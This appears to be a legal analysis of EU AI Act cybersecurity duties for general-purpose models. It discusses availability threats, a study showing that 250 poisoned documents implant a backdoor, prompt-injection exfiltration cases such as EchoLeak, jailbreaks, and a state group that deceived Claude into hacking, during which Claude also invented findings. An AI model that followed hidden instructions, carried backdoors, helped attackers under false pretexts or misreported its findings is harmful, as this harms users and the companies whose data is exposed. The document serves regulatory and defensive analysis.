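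LiteLLM is neither a model nor physical infrastructure, and publishing it does not by itself make its maker subject to the Article 55 duties. A compromise of such software matters under Article 55(1)(d) if a model provider runs it on machines with access to the weights, because the malware could then reach the model. If the malware steals only a customer's key, the provider is in the same position as with any other stolen key. The Mercor breach is less closely related to the duty, but Recital 115 mentions securing data sets, so a provider that sends sensitive training data to suppliers should check how they store it.

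The *Code of Practice* offers little against this kind of attack. Apart from its reviews of software that can reach the weights, Appendix 4 has no measure for vetting the outside software that signatories install. Its measure on regular updates is good advice in general, but the victims of both LiteLLM attacks were the people who installed the newest version at once, so a signatory could install malware by following it.

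### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security has three classic aims. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means nobody can alter the data or the system without authorisation. Availability means authorised users can access the system and its data when they need to. For a hosted model, theft of the weights is a loss of confidentiality, secret changes to them are a loss of integrity, and an outage is a loss of availability.

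Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice* covers unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft, which are mostly threats to confidentiality. It also usually covers attacks on integrity, because an attacker has to gain access to change anything. It covers attacks on availability only when the attackers break in first.

| Event | Aim defeated | Within Commitment 6? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder alters the weights on a live server | Integrity | Yes, as unauthorised access |
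| Criminals break in, encrypt the provider's files and demand a ransom | Availability, and often confidentiality | Yes, if they gain access to the model |
| Attackers flood the service with traffic until it stops answering | Availability | Apparently not |
| A drone destroys the data centre | Availability | Apparently not |
| An employee wrecks a training cluster | Availability | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because Appendix 4.4 includes "sabotage to model training and use" among the insider risks that signatories must reduce, but the only measure it gives is to check training data for tampering. That would not stop an employee from physically damaging servers. The site controls in Appendix 4.2 would not stop a drone, which does not need to pass through an entrance. Appendix 4.5 calls for a security team that can handle "recovery for security breaches", but no measure calls for spare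 capacity, backups or a second site.

This omission makes sense given the Code's purpose. If a drone destroys the only copy of a model that could help people build weapons, the provider suffers a serious loss, but the public is arguably safer.

Even so, an attack on availability can weaken confidentiality. A provider that loses a data centre may rush copies of its weights to other sites, as AWS advised its customers to do with their work, and each new copy needs the same encryption and controls as the old one. Commitment 6 continues until a model's parameters are public or "securely deleted", so it still covers weights on a drive in the damaged building, even if the provider can no longer reach them. Encryption protects those weights if the keys were stored elsewhere or survive only in secure hardware, so the provider would need to know where the keys are.

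### Whether the Act itself covers an outage

EU law generally treats availability as part of security. The NIS2 Directive defines the security of network and information systems as their ability to resist events that may compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. Recital 115 of the AI Act also mentions defence against "cyberattacks" separately from unauthorised access and theft, and flooding a service with traffic is a cyberattack by any ordinary definition. The purpose clause of Commitment 6 of the Code does not use the word "cyberattacks". On the wording alone, Article 55(1)(d) therefore seems to go further than the Code.

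The main objection is that Chapter V sets special duties for these models because of systemic risk, and an outage may not be a systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), a model's reach can make a risk large enough to count as systemic, but the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities.

If a mediocre model with 50 million EU users and a leading model with 200,000 both failed for a week, the mediocre model's failure would probably do far more damage. This suggests that the harm depends on how many people rely on the service rather than on how capable the model is, as it would with email or online banking. The Gulf strikes disrupted ordinary cloud services in the same way. Appendix 1.2 of the Code makes a similar distinction, treating specificity to high-impact capabilities as essential to a systemic risk and dependence on reach only as a contributing characteristic. None of the four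 risks that the Code requires every signatory to consider is an outage.

One reasonable reply is that customers may depend on a leading model because no other can do the work. If hospitals or power companies relied on abilities that only one model had, they could not switch to a weaker one during an outage, and the harm would follow from the model's capabilities as well as its reach. The Code asks signatories to draw on "risks to critical sectors or infrastructure" when compiling their own list of risks, and it names "lack of appropriate infrastructure security" as a possible source of risk. The reply is strongest where no substitute exists, and weak while several companies sell models of similar ability and customers can switch between them in a few days.

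An outage that affects the safeguards is a much stronger case for applying Article 55. Filters run separately from the model, so attackers can overload them while the model keeps running. If the provider has set the system to let requests through when a filter does not respond, users can then get unchecked answers from a dangerous model. That risk is specific to what the model can do. A provider can remove most of it by making the model refuse requests whenever the filters are down, so that the attack causes only an outage.

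Point (d) does not itself require a systemic risk, so the duty seems to cover availability but to require little protection of it for its own sake. The "adequate" level depends on the risks, and an ordinary outage mostly harms paying customers, who have contracts with the provider. The Commission could reasonably expect a provider to keep its filters from failing open and to consider where it stores the weights, but not to shoot down drones. After Iran published its list of targets, a provider that stored its only copy of a safety-critical system in the Gulf would struggle to argue that an attack there was unforeseeable.

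An outage can also trigger the reporting duty in point (c) without any breach of point (d). If a model goes offline and an AI system that relies on it in a hospital or power grid malfunctions, causing a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the event may fit the Act's definition of a serious incident. Signatories to the Code have two days to send an initial report about such a disruption, and ten days if someone has died.

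### What other EU laws require of data centres

Operators of data centres and cloud services have their own duties under the NIS2 Directive, which member states apply through national law. As adopted in 2022, it covers medium-sized and large companies that sell these services in the EU. They must manage risks to their systems and the systems' physical environment from any cause, including hacking, fire, flood and power failure. The required measures include backups, disaster recovery and the security of suppliers. Operators must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

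The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, adopted on the same day as NIS2, deals with physical and other non-cyber threats to essential services such as energy and transport. Member states identify the most important operators, which must then assess their risks and take measures to prevent disruption and recover from it. The directive covers digital infrastructure but exempts operators in that sector from these duties because NIS2 already covers their physical security. It still affects data centres indirectly through the duties it places on power companies.

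These laws reduce the need to read a demanding availability duty into Article 55, though they leave gaps. NIS2 regulates companies that sell data-centre services, and its preamble excludes data centres that a company owns and runs for itself. A developer that trains models in its own building might therefore have no duties as a data-centre operator, although it may count as a cloud provider if it sells access to its models. NIS2 also applies to services offered in the EU, whereas Article 55 applies to the model, wherever it is trained. If a provider trains a model in a privately owned cluster in the Gulf and then sells it in Europe, Article 55(1)(d) may be the only one of these laws that protects the cluster.

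## Poisoned training data and instructions hidden in inputs

Attackers can change how a model behaves without breaking into a server. Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not intend. Attackers can do this by publishing text on the public web, where developers get most of their training data. Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a model will process, so that it follows them instead of the user's. Attackers can do this when companies connect models to inboxes and websites that outsiders can write to. Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, in which the user tries to defeat the model's refusals. The AI Act treats attacks such as data poisoning and prompt injection as a cybersecurity matter for high-risk AI systems, but Article 55(1)(d) mentions neither.

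### How little poisoned data an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much planted text it takes to corrupt a model. They worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught the models to write gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared in the input, a type of hidden behaviour called a backdoor.

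The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. One earlier experiment poisoned 0.1% of the data. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so 0.1% would be 260 million. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total.

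The gibberish backdoor is close to harmless, and the team chose it because they could measure it without further training. They also tested fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, with more worrying results. Poisoned fine-tuning examples made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests when the trigger appeared. For the Llama model, the attack's success still depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

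The experiments leave two large gaps. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in initial training survives realistic fine-tuning, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In one of their own tests, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The models were also small. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the largest took about 2 × 10^22 operations, some 500 times below the threshold for systemic risk in Article 51. Davies and Gal (2025), two of the co-authors, published a summary under the same title that describes the result as holding "regardless of model size", but the evidence supports this only within the range of sizes tested.

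### EchoLeak and the data in Copilot's reach

In January 2025 Aim Security found a flaw, later named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot drew on that email to answer a later question from the employee, it could send confidential information to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. The data at risk included any emails and internal files that the employee could open, according to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025).

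Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, without customers having to do anything, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection taking data out of an AI system in commercial use. That description fits what the flaw made possible, but the only recorded leak is the researchers' own demonstration.

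Researchers reported a flaw similar to Microsoft's in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. When a user had connected the feature to a Gmail account, a crafted email could make it send out private data from the inbox. Because the data left from OpenAI's servers, the user's employer might have seen no trace of it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes another case, in which instructions hidden on a website made Google's programming agent, Antigravity, steal a user's credentials and code.

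### The list in Article 15(5)

Under Article 15 of the Act, providers must design and develop high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Article 15(5), these systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to "alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities", and the technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, these solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks on weaknesses specific to AI. The paragraph's list of these attacks is much more specific than anything in Chapter V.

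| Attack named in Article 15(5) | What the attacker does | Nearest wording in Recital 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulates the training data | Securing "data sets" |
| Model poisoning | Manipulates ready-made components used in training, or the trained model | Securing "model weights" |
| Inputs designed to cause a mistake | Leaves the model alone and crafts what it receives | "Circumvention of safety measures", if the input defeats a safeguard |
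| Confidentiality attacks | Extracts information about the training data or the model | "Model theft", if the attacker recovers the model itself |

The list ends with "model flaws", a phrase with no settled meaning in machine learning. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, suggest that it means flaws that let someone exploit a weakness specific to AI. They propose testing for such a weakness by asking whether it would disappear if the developer replaced the AI model with a program that follows fixed rules. EchoLeak passes this test because a conventional search tool would have treated the hidden instructions as text to find or ignore, and could not have acted on them. The list does not name prompt injection, but it fits the entry on inputs designed to cause a mistake.

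### What the missing list in Article 55 implies

The legislator may have used "cybersecurity" in a single wide sense throughout the Act, in which case the attacks listed in Article 15(5) also fall under Article 55(1)(d). The list supports this reading because it seems to illustrate what cybersecurity involves for AI rather than add to it. Recital 76, reproduced in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), describes the role of cybersecurity as making AI systems resilient against attempts by malicious third parties to alter their behaviour. The drafting history also supports it, since Nolte and colleagues show that the policy papers preceding the Act put resistance to attacks under robustness and that the Commission's first draft moved it to cybersecurity.

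The AI Office has also used the word "cybersecurity" broadly. *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, an April 2025 training presentation by one of its legal officers (Jugel, 2025), states that cybersecurity is "not just security of IT infrastructure". But the statement is on a slide about the safety of AI systems, and the slide on general-purpose models mentions only transparency and risk management. A training presentation also would not carry much weight in court.

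The practical argument for reading "cybersecurity protection" widely is better than the textual ones. The maker of a recruitment tool must guard against data poisoning, but if it builds the tool on another company's model, it cannot inspect the data that trained that model. It would be strange to impose the duty only on the toolmaker when the model's provider is the one able to carry it out.

The opposing inference is that the legislator named these attacks in Article 15 and chose not to name them in Article 55. This is somewhat persuasive because other parts of Article 55 address manipulation. Point (a) requires adversarial testing and point (b) requires the mitigation of systemic risks, and Article 15 contains neither duty. The attacks are therefore still regulated even though point (d) does not list them. The wording also differs, since Article 15 requires the system itself to have cybersecurity,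 while Article 55 requires protection "for" the model, which suggests something the provider puts around it.

The Act also uses the word "cybersecurity" inconsistently. Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 15 divides threats by intention, with accidents under robustness and deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. Recital 115 puts accidental leakage under cybersecurity protection. However, the rules on general-purpose models were added to the text late, and their drafters may never have compared them with Article 15, so it is hard to read the silence as a deliberate choice.

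Neither inference is strong enough to decide the matter alone. A more useful test is how each attack affects what Article 55(1)(d) protects. Poisoning changes the model itself by putting a backdoor in the weights, while an injected instruction changes what the model does on one occasion and leaves the weights unchanged.

### Poisoning and the duty to protect the model

Poisoning therefore fits Article 55(1)(d) fairly well, even on the narrow reading, which treats the model as an asset that outsiders may damage. The clearest case is an intruder or employee who alters training data in the provider's own storage, because Recital 115 recommends securing data sets and an unauthorised person has interfered with something the provider holds.

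The better view is that the cybersecurity duty covers poisoned web pages if the hidden behaviour they cause could contribute to a systemic risk. This is less clear than in the case of a break-in, because the attacker only publishes text, usually lawfully, and the provider collects it and trains on it. A provider could argue that this is a data quality problem, and that "securing" a data set means keeping people out of it. But the recital concerns systemic risks associated with "malicious use or attacks", and planting a backdoor is an attack in the ordinary sense. A backdoor that switched off refusals would also circumvent the model's safety measures before the provider had finished building them. A backdoor that only made the model write gibberish in response to an odd phrase probably would not meet the systemic risk condition.

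Measure 3.1 of the *Code of Practice*, on gathering information for the analysis of systemic risks, mentions poisoning as something to look for in training data. The measure falls under Commitment 3, so it is part of risk assessment, not security. The check for tampered training data in Appendix 4.4 is a security measure, but it comes under insider threats. The purpose of Commitment 6 does not describe poisoning through an outsider's web page. A signatory whose model is exempt from Commitment 6 has only the review under Measure 3.1 to check for poisoning.

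Manually checking a sample of the training data is unlikely to find planted documents. If the average document were 1,000 tokens long, a training set of 260 billion tokens would contain 260 million documents, and a random check of 100,000 of them would find at least one of 250 planted documents only about 9% of the time. Adversarial testing under point (a) can also miss a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until it receives the trigger, which the testers do not know. Adequate protection would have to rely on automatic filtering, records of where data came from, and searches of the trained model for hidden behaviour. Souly and colleagues note that the defender has the advantage of moving last, because the attacker must choose the documents before the developer inspects the data and the model.

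Fine-tuning data deserves closer control than web text. The sets are much smaller, so a provider can check a larger share of them, and providers often buy the data from outside contractors whom an attacker could infiltrate. Intruders at Mercor, a training-data supplier, reportedly stole information. Someone with the same access could have changed the data instead, and the provider would have had no original to compare it with unless the supplier kept a copy. A provider that checks its suppliers only for confidentiality could therefore miss weaknesses that allow tampering.

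Since October 2025, it has also been difficult for a provider to claim that the size of its training set was a sufficient defence against poisoning. That would help the Commission prove negligence, but the Commission would still have to show that the measures the provider neglected were available and effective, and research on such defences is at an early stage.

### Prompt injection, the model and the product

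Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's question, the developer's standing instructions and any retrieved documents as one stream of text, and cannot reliably distinguish which parts it should obey. This weakness is in the model, so changing the interface would not remove it. The harm, however, depends on the product. The same email would achieve nothing against an assistant that could not read internal files, or one that could not send information out. Reddy and Gujral describe changes to Copilot that limit the content it takes in and its use of messages from outside.

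The Act does not precisely distinguish a model from the system built around it, which can also include databases and input and output filters. Nolte and colleagues conclude that Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess each component individually, including the model. Article 55(1)(d) covers only the model and its physical infrastructure. Under Recital 114, that duty continues after the model is built into a product but does not extend to the product itself.

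The confidential data in EchoLeak belonged to Microsoft's customers and was stored in their accounts. Nobody took or altered the model. To bring such a flaw under Article 55(1)(d), the Commission would have to argue that a model is badly protected if outsiders can steer it. That argument requires both the wide sense of "cybersecurity" and the broad reading of point (d). It is possible, since Article 15(5) applies almost the same idea to AI systems. But every successful injection would then count as evidence against the model's provider, even if a sensible product design would have stopped it.

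OpenAI both supplied the model and ran the product in the Deep Research case, as Google did with its programming agent, but the duties for each role remain separate. OpenAI would be responsible for its model under Article 55 and for an insecure research feature under whatever rules apply to the feature. If another company made the product, Article 53(1)(b) would still require the model's provider to give that company the information needed for a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations. Susceptibility to hidden instructions is an obvious limitation to disclose. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the duty is underspecified and that a provider might offer only general caveats, with few ways for the downstream company to demand more.

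### The product maker's own duties

The maker of a high-risk AI system must meet Article 15. An assistant like Copilot may count as high-risk even though it is ordinarily used to search and summarise. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026 would treat a system with many purposes as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A bare disclaimer would not be enough where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. However, Article 15 does not yet bind the makers of these products, because the high-risk rules are among the last parts of the Act to apply.

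The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU regulation, sets cybersecurity requirements for "products with digital elements", broadly hardware and software. It can apply to AI systems that are not classified as high-risk, such as an ordinary email assistant. Jugel describes it as the general law for digital products, with the AI Act adding rules specific to AI. When a high-risk AI system falls under both laws, Recital 77 of the AI Act lets the provider show compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act. According to the presentation, one conformity assessment then covers both laws, by default using the AI Act's procedure.

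The phrase "products with digital elements" fits less well for a service that runs entirely on its maker's servers, as much of Copilot does. If the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover a hosted service, the maker may still have duties under the NIS2 Directive as a cloud provider. The Commission oversees general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities generally oversee AI systems. If the Commission treated product flaws as breaches of Article 55(1)(d), it would be holding the model's provider responsible for something that these other laws assign to the product's maker.

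### Injected instructions that reach the weights

Article 55(1)(d) covers prompt injection when the hijacked product is the provider's own and has access to the model's files. AI companies use agents internally to write code and run experiments, and those agents read outside material such as web pages and software packages. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that attackers could hijack such an agent to steal models and code, and compares it to a trusted insider. The hidden instruction would then be a way to commit an ordinary theft, and finding a breach would require neither the wide sense of "cybersecurity" nor the broad reading.

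The Code's existing measures suit this case better than they suit poisoning. An agent that processes untrusted text should rarely be on the list of authorised programs that signatories keep under Appendix 4.3. If it has to be on the list, the provider needs to limit what it can copy or send, on the assumption that someone will eventually succeed in giving it instructions. The same applies to agents that can edit training data, since a hijacked one could plant the 250 documents from inside.

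## Jailbreaks and malicious use

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its Claude models to break into companies and government agencies. The hackers used Anthropic's paid service rather than a stolen copy of the model, and they got Claude's help by lying about who they were. The risk duty in Article 55(1)(b) covers this kind of misuse, but lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the cybersecurity duty in point (d) does too.

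### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

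The group built its own software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. A human operator chose a target, and the software split the attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. The copies looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. The operators' main role was to approve important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

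Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the operators told the model that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Each small task also looked innocent on its own. Anthropic's monitoring detected the sustained activity only after the campaign was under way. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect harmful requests and answers, and began work on earlier detection.

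There are good reasons to doubt parts of this account. Anthropic names no victims and publishes no technical traces, such as the addresses the hackers used, that other security teams could check. It also acknowledges that it can see only what happens in Claude. It could not see work the operators did by hand or with other tools, so Claude's share of the work is hard to establish. Anthropic also reports that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its claims. The basic story, which is all the legal questions depend on, is more credible because a company has little reason to invent a failure of its own safeguards.

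Better refusals alone might not have stopped the group. In a later description of its safeguards, Anthropic classes penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) as "high-risk dual use", meaning that whether the work is legitimate or harmful depends on who does it and with what authorisation. A model cannot verify either from the request alone, but the provider can check customers' identities or look for suspicious patterns across thousands of requests. At its peak, GTG-1002 sent several requests a second, which no human tester could do.

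Anthropic does not explain how the group got its accounts. If the group used false identities, which seems likely because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, the Commission could treat the case as unauthorised access without deciding whether jailbreaks count. It is also unclear whether Article 55 applied to the model, because Anthropic does not identify the version the group used. The duties had begun six weeks earlier, but providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

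Similar campaigns have occurred. The malware reference site Malpedia lists 37 labels of the same type for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report.

### Where the Code puts jailbreaks

The *Code of Practice* covers jailbreaks under Commitment 5, on safety mitigations. Measure 5.1 requires these mitigations to be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. Signatories must take the model's release and distribution strategy into account. The measure's examples of mitigations include filtering training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, checking its inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users.

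Commitment 6 omits the circumvention of safety measures, which looks odd given the Code's references to the Act. The Code bases both Commitment 5 and Commitment 6 on Article 55(1) and Recital 114, but it cites Recital 115, which mentions circumvention, only for Commitment 6.

Measure 4.1 does address circumvention, by requiring the safety margin in risk decisions to allow for mitigations "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". A signatory could argue that this satisfies Recital 115, which states only that cybersecurity protection should "duly consider" circumvention. That is a good argument if the signatory actually analysed how its mitigations could be circumvented.

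### Why the duty may stop at the provider's assets

On the narrow reading, point (d) protects the model and its infrastructure as assets. The layout of Article 55(1) supports this reading. Point (a) already requires adversarial testing, which is how providers find jailbreaks, and point (b) requires them to mitigate risks from the model's use. If point (d) also covered jailbreaks, the Act would regulate them in three places.

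A jailbreak also leaves the protected objects unchanged. GTG-1002's use of Claude did not alter the model's weights or damage Anthropic's servers, and the next customer got the same model. The victims were third parties. The measures that Recital 115 suggests all secure the provider's assets, and none of them would have hindered the group. Stronger encryption of the weights, for example, would not have stopped it from prompting the model.

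Recital 110 also lists model security and the removal of guardrails separately, which suggests that the drafters did not regard guardrails as part of security.

*Regulating AI Agents* gives this reading some support. It says that once a company builds a model into a product, the aim shifts from protecting the model itself to ensuring that the product can resist manipulation, and it associates the second aim with Article 15. This implies that the rules on models mostly concern theft and copying. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), a guide for software developers, also lists the cybersecurity obligation separately from the obligation to mitigate risk, but it is only following the order of Article 55.

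### Why it may reach jailbreaks

The best argument for the broad reading is the wording of Recital 115. It refers to "circumvention of safety measures", of which a jailbreak is the most obvious example, and the same sentence mentions "malicious use" as well as attacks. A customer can misuse a hosted model without touching any of the provider's assets, so supporters of the narrow reading have to explain why the drafters mentioned malicious use at all.

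The wide sense of "cybersecurity" in Article 15(5) also supports treating jailbreaks as a cybersecurity matter. A passage of the Act's preamble, reproduced in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describes adversarial attacks on trained models as one kind of cyberattack, and Recital 115 mentions defence against "cyberattacks". If the word has the same meaning in both places, jailbreaks would fall within Recital 115 even without the phrase about circumvention. This argument is weakened by the fact that the passage about adversarial attacks explains the rules for high-risk systems, not those for general-purpose models.

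The broad reading also fits how many people in the field talk. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, calls its ranking of jailbreak resistance the "AI Security Leaderboard". Anthropic draws on the tools software companies use for security flaws, including a public programme through which researchers submit jailbreaks, and compares its draft severity scale with the standard one for software vulnerabilities. In September 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published work with the country's National Cyber Security Centre on adapting software vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. An ordinary reader could therefore describe a model with easily defeated safeguards as insecure, but applying cybersecurity methods to jailbreaks doesn't make jailbreaks a cybersecurity matter.

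*Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) summarises Article 55(1) in a table as a single duty to establish cybersecurity and test adversarially for systemic risks. This shows that technical readers may see the two as belonging together, but it is weak support for that reading because a table has to be brief.

The purpose of the cybersecurity requirement is another argument for covering jailbreaks. Even a provider that guards its weights perfectly achieves little if anyone can get the same dangerous help with a clever prompt. The usual reply, which is fair, is that point (b) already serves this purpose.

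The broad reading, which takes its wide sense of cybersecurity from Article 15, would leave providers without a standard for how robust a model must be. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) points out that Article 15 sets general objectives without metrics or thresholds. It is also hard to say which safeguards would count. Refusals are part of the weights and filters are not, so a strict version of the broad reading would cover only refusals, even though providers rely heavily on filters to stop what refusals miss. Measure 5.1 of the Code avoids this problem by covering both.

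### Tampering as a middle position

A middle reading would cover circumvention only where someone interferes with the safeguards themselves. This would include an intruder who disables a filter, or anyone who retrains the model so that it stops refusing, because both change something the provider built and is supposed to protect. Jailbreaking through prompts alone would fall outside this reading because it changes neither the model nor its filters.

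This middle reading gives the recital's phrase some effect, still fits an article about protecting the model, and avoids treating every successful prompt as a security failure. However, it has to give "circumvention" in the recital a less natural meaning to respect the article's wording. To circumvent something usually means to go round it, and a burglar who climbs in through a window has circumvented the lock without damaging it.

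That drawback seems acceptable, because an article takes priority over a recital. The middle reading is also easier to apply, since a change to a filter or to the weights leaves records that the AI Office can inspect. Whether a prompt was a jailbreak, however, often depends on who sent it and why.

### One dangerous answer by four routes

Suppose a model could write a working attack on a water company's control system, and its safeguards should prevent this. Four people get the attack in different ways. One customer gets past the safeguards with an invented story. Another uploads examples to the provider's fine-tuning service, which trains a copy of the model on them so that it complies with the request. A thief steals the weights and trains away the refusals on a private machine. An employee turns off the filter for a friend's account without permission.

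| Route | Narrow reading of point (d) | Middle reading | Broad reading | Place in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Commitment 5 |
| Fine-tuning through the provider | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered | Commitment 5 |
| Stripping stolen weights | Covered, because of the theft | Covered | Covered | Commitment 6, and Commitment 5 for the refusals |
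| Employee turns off a filter | Probably covered | Covered | Covered | Commitment 5, and probably 6 |

Fine-tuning is the hardest route to classify. The customer has permission to change the copy's weights, so on the narrow reading this is misuse of a service. On the middle reading, the change matters because, unlike a single prompt, it removes a safeguard for every later request. The provider could object that it sold the customer the means to make changes, but it is in a good position to protect the model's refusals because it keeps the altered copy on its own servers and can check the uploaded examples and test the result.

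If someone steals a model's weights, the provider's failure is the theft itself. The thief can remove the model's refusals, so the provider should judge how much protection the weights need by what the model could do without refusals.

The narrow reading probably covers the employee's case, although a filter is neither the model nor its physical infrastructure, because the employee made an unauthorised change to software on the servers that run the model, and the Code expects signatories to guard against hostile insiders. If a manager had turned off the filter for a paying customer with the company's approval, that would have been a company decision about risk, which belongs under point (b).

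All four people end up with the same attack, and the public faces much the same danger. This supports judging the provider by the outcome, as point (b) does. It gives less support for reading point (d) broadly, because the routes call for quite different precautions.

### What the classification changes

Under point (b), a provider has to mitigate the risk and can choose how. It could remove dangerous material from the training data, restrict the model to vetted users or make its safeguards harder to defeat. A model with weak refusals may comply with point (b) if it cannot provide anything very dangerous. Under the broad reading of point (d), the weak refusals themselves would be the problem, and the Commission would not have to prove a systemic risk first. The difference is smaller in practice, because what counts as "adequate" protection also depends on the risk.

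Putting jailbreaks under safety mitigations is in some ways stricter for signatories, because only Commitment 6 exempts weaker models and stops applying once a model is published. If the drafters had moved jailbreak resistance into Commitment 6 to match Recital 115, a signatory with an exempt model could have ignored it. Under the current Code, that signatory must still make its safeguards robust enough for the risk.

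The classification also determines what a signatory must tell the AI Office. In the Model Report, the signatory describes its safety mitigations, how they meet Measure 5.1, and their limitations. In a separate entry, it describes its Security Goal, its security mitigations and how they meet that goal. It has to identify the attackers it means to stop only in the security entry, so it can describe its safety mitigations as robust without specifying against whom. However, the security entry does not expressly require it to disclose limitations. The Office would learn more if signatories identified the attackers and disclosed the limitations for both kinds of mitigation.

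Point (b) applies to all four routes, so a provider with weak safeguards cannot avoid Article 55 by showing that point (d) doesn't apply. Whichever point applies, the maximum fine is the same and the Commission must show intent or negligence. The Code's five-day deadline for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach doesn't depend on the classification either. It applies where the model's involvement led to the breach, which fits GTG-1002 fairly well. A signatory in Anthropic's position would have to report within five days of learning that its model had been involved in a serious intrusion, even if mapping the whole campaign took ten days.

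### How well safeguards hold

Tests by outsiders and developers suggest that safeguards have improved a lot but that skilled attackers can still get past most of them. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested. Its testers also looked for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work for a wide range of harmful requests. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

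Several hours of expert work is not much for a determined attacker, and software may replace some of the experts. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Developers also search for jailbreaks in their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on Nvidia A100 chips or their equivalent, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of the GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026. OpenAI also reports how the models behave without the filters that surround them in use. On a set of severe biology prompts, the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave a safe response 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for its predecessor. Developers do not rely on refusals alone because the models still give some unsafe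 responses without those filters.

AISI nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security company Penligent that summarises OpenAI's system card. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used software tools, and they seemed to leave its hacking ability intact. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and added mitigations.

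FAR.AI's results for the same model look much better. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI built a toolkit of known jailbreak techniques, ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

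| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields tested, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably more than $14,000 |

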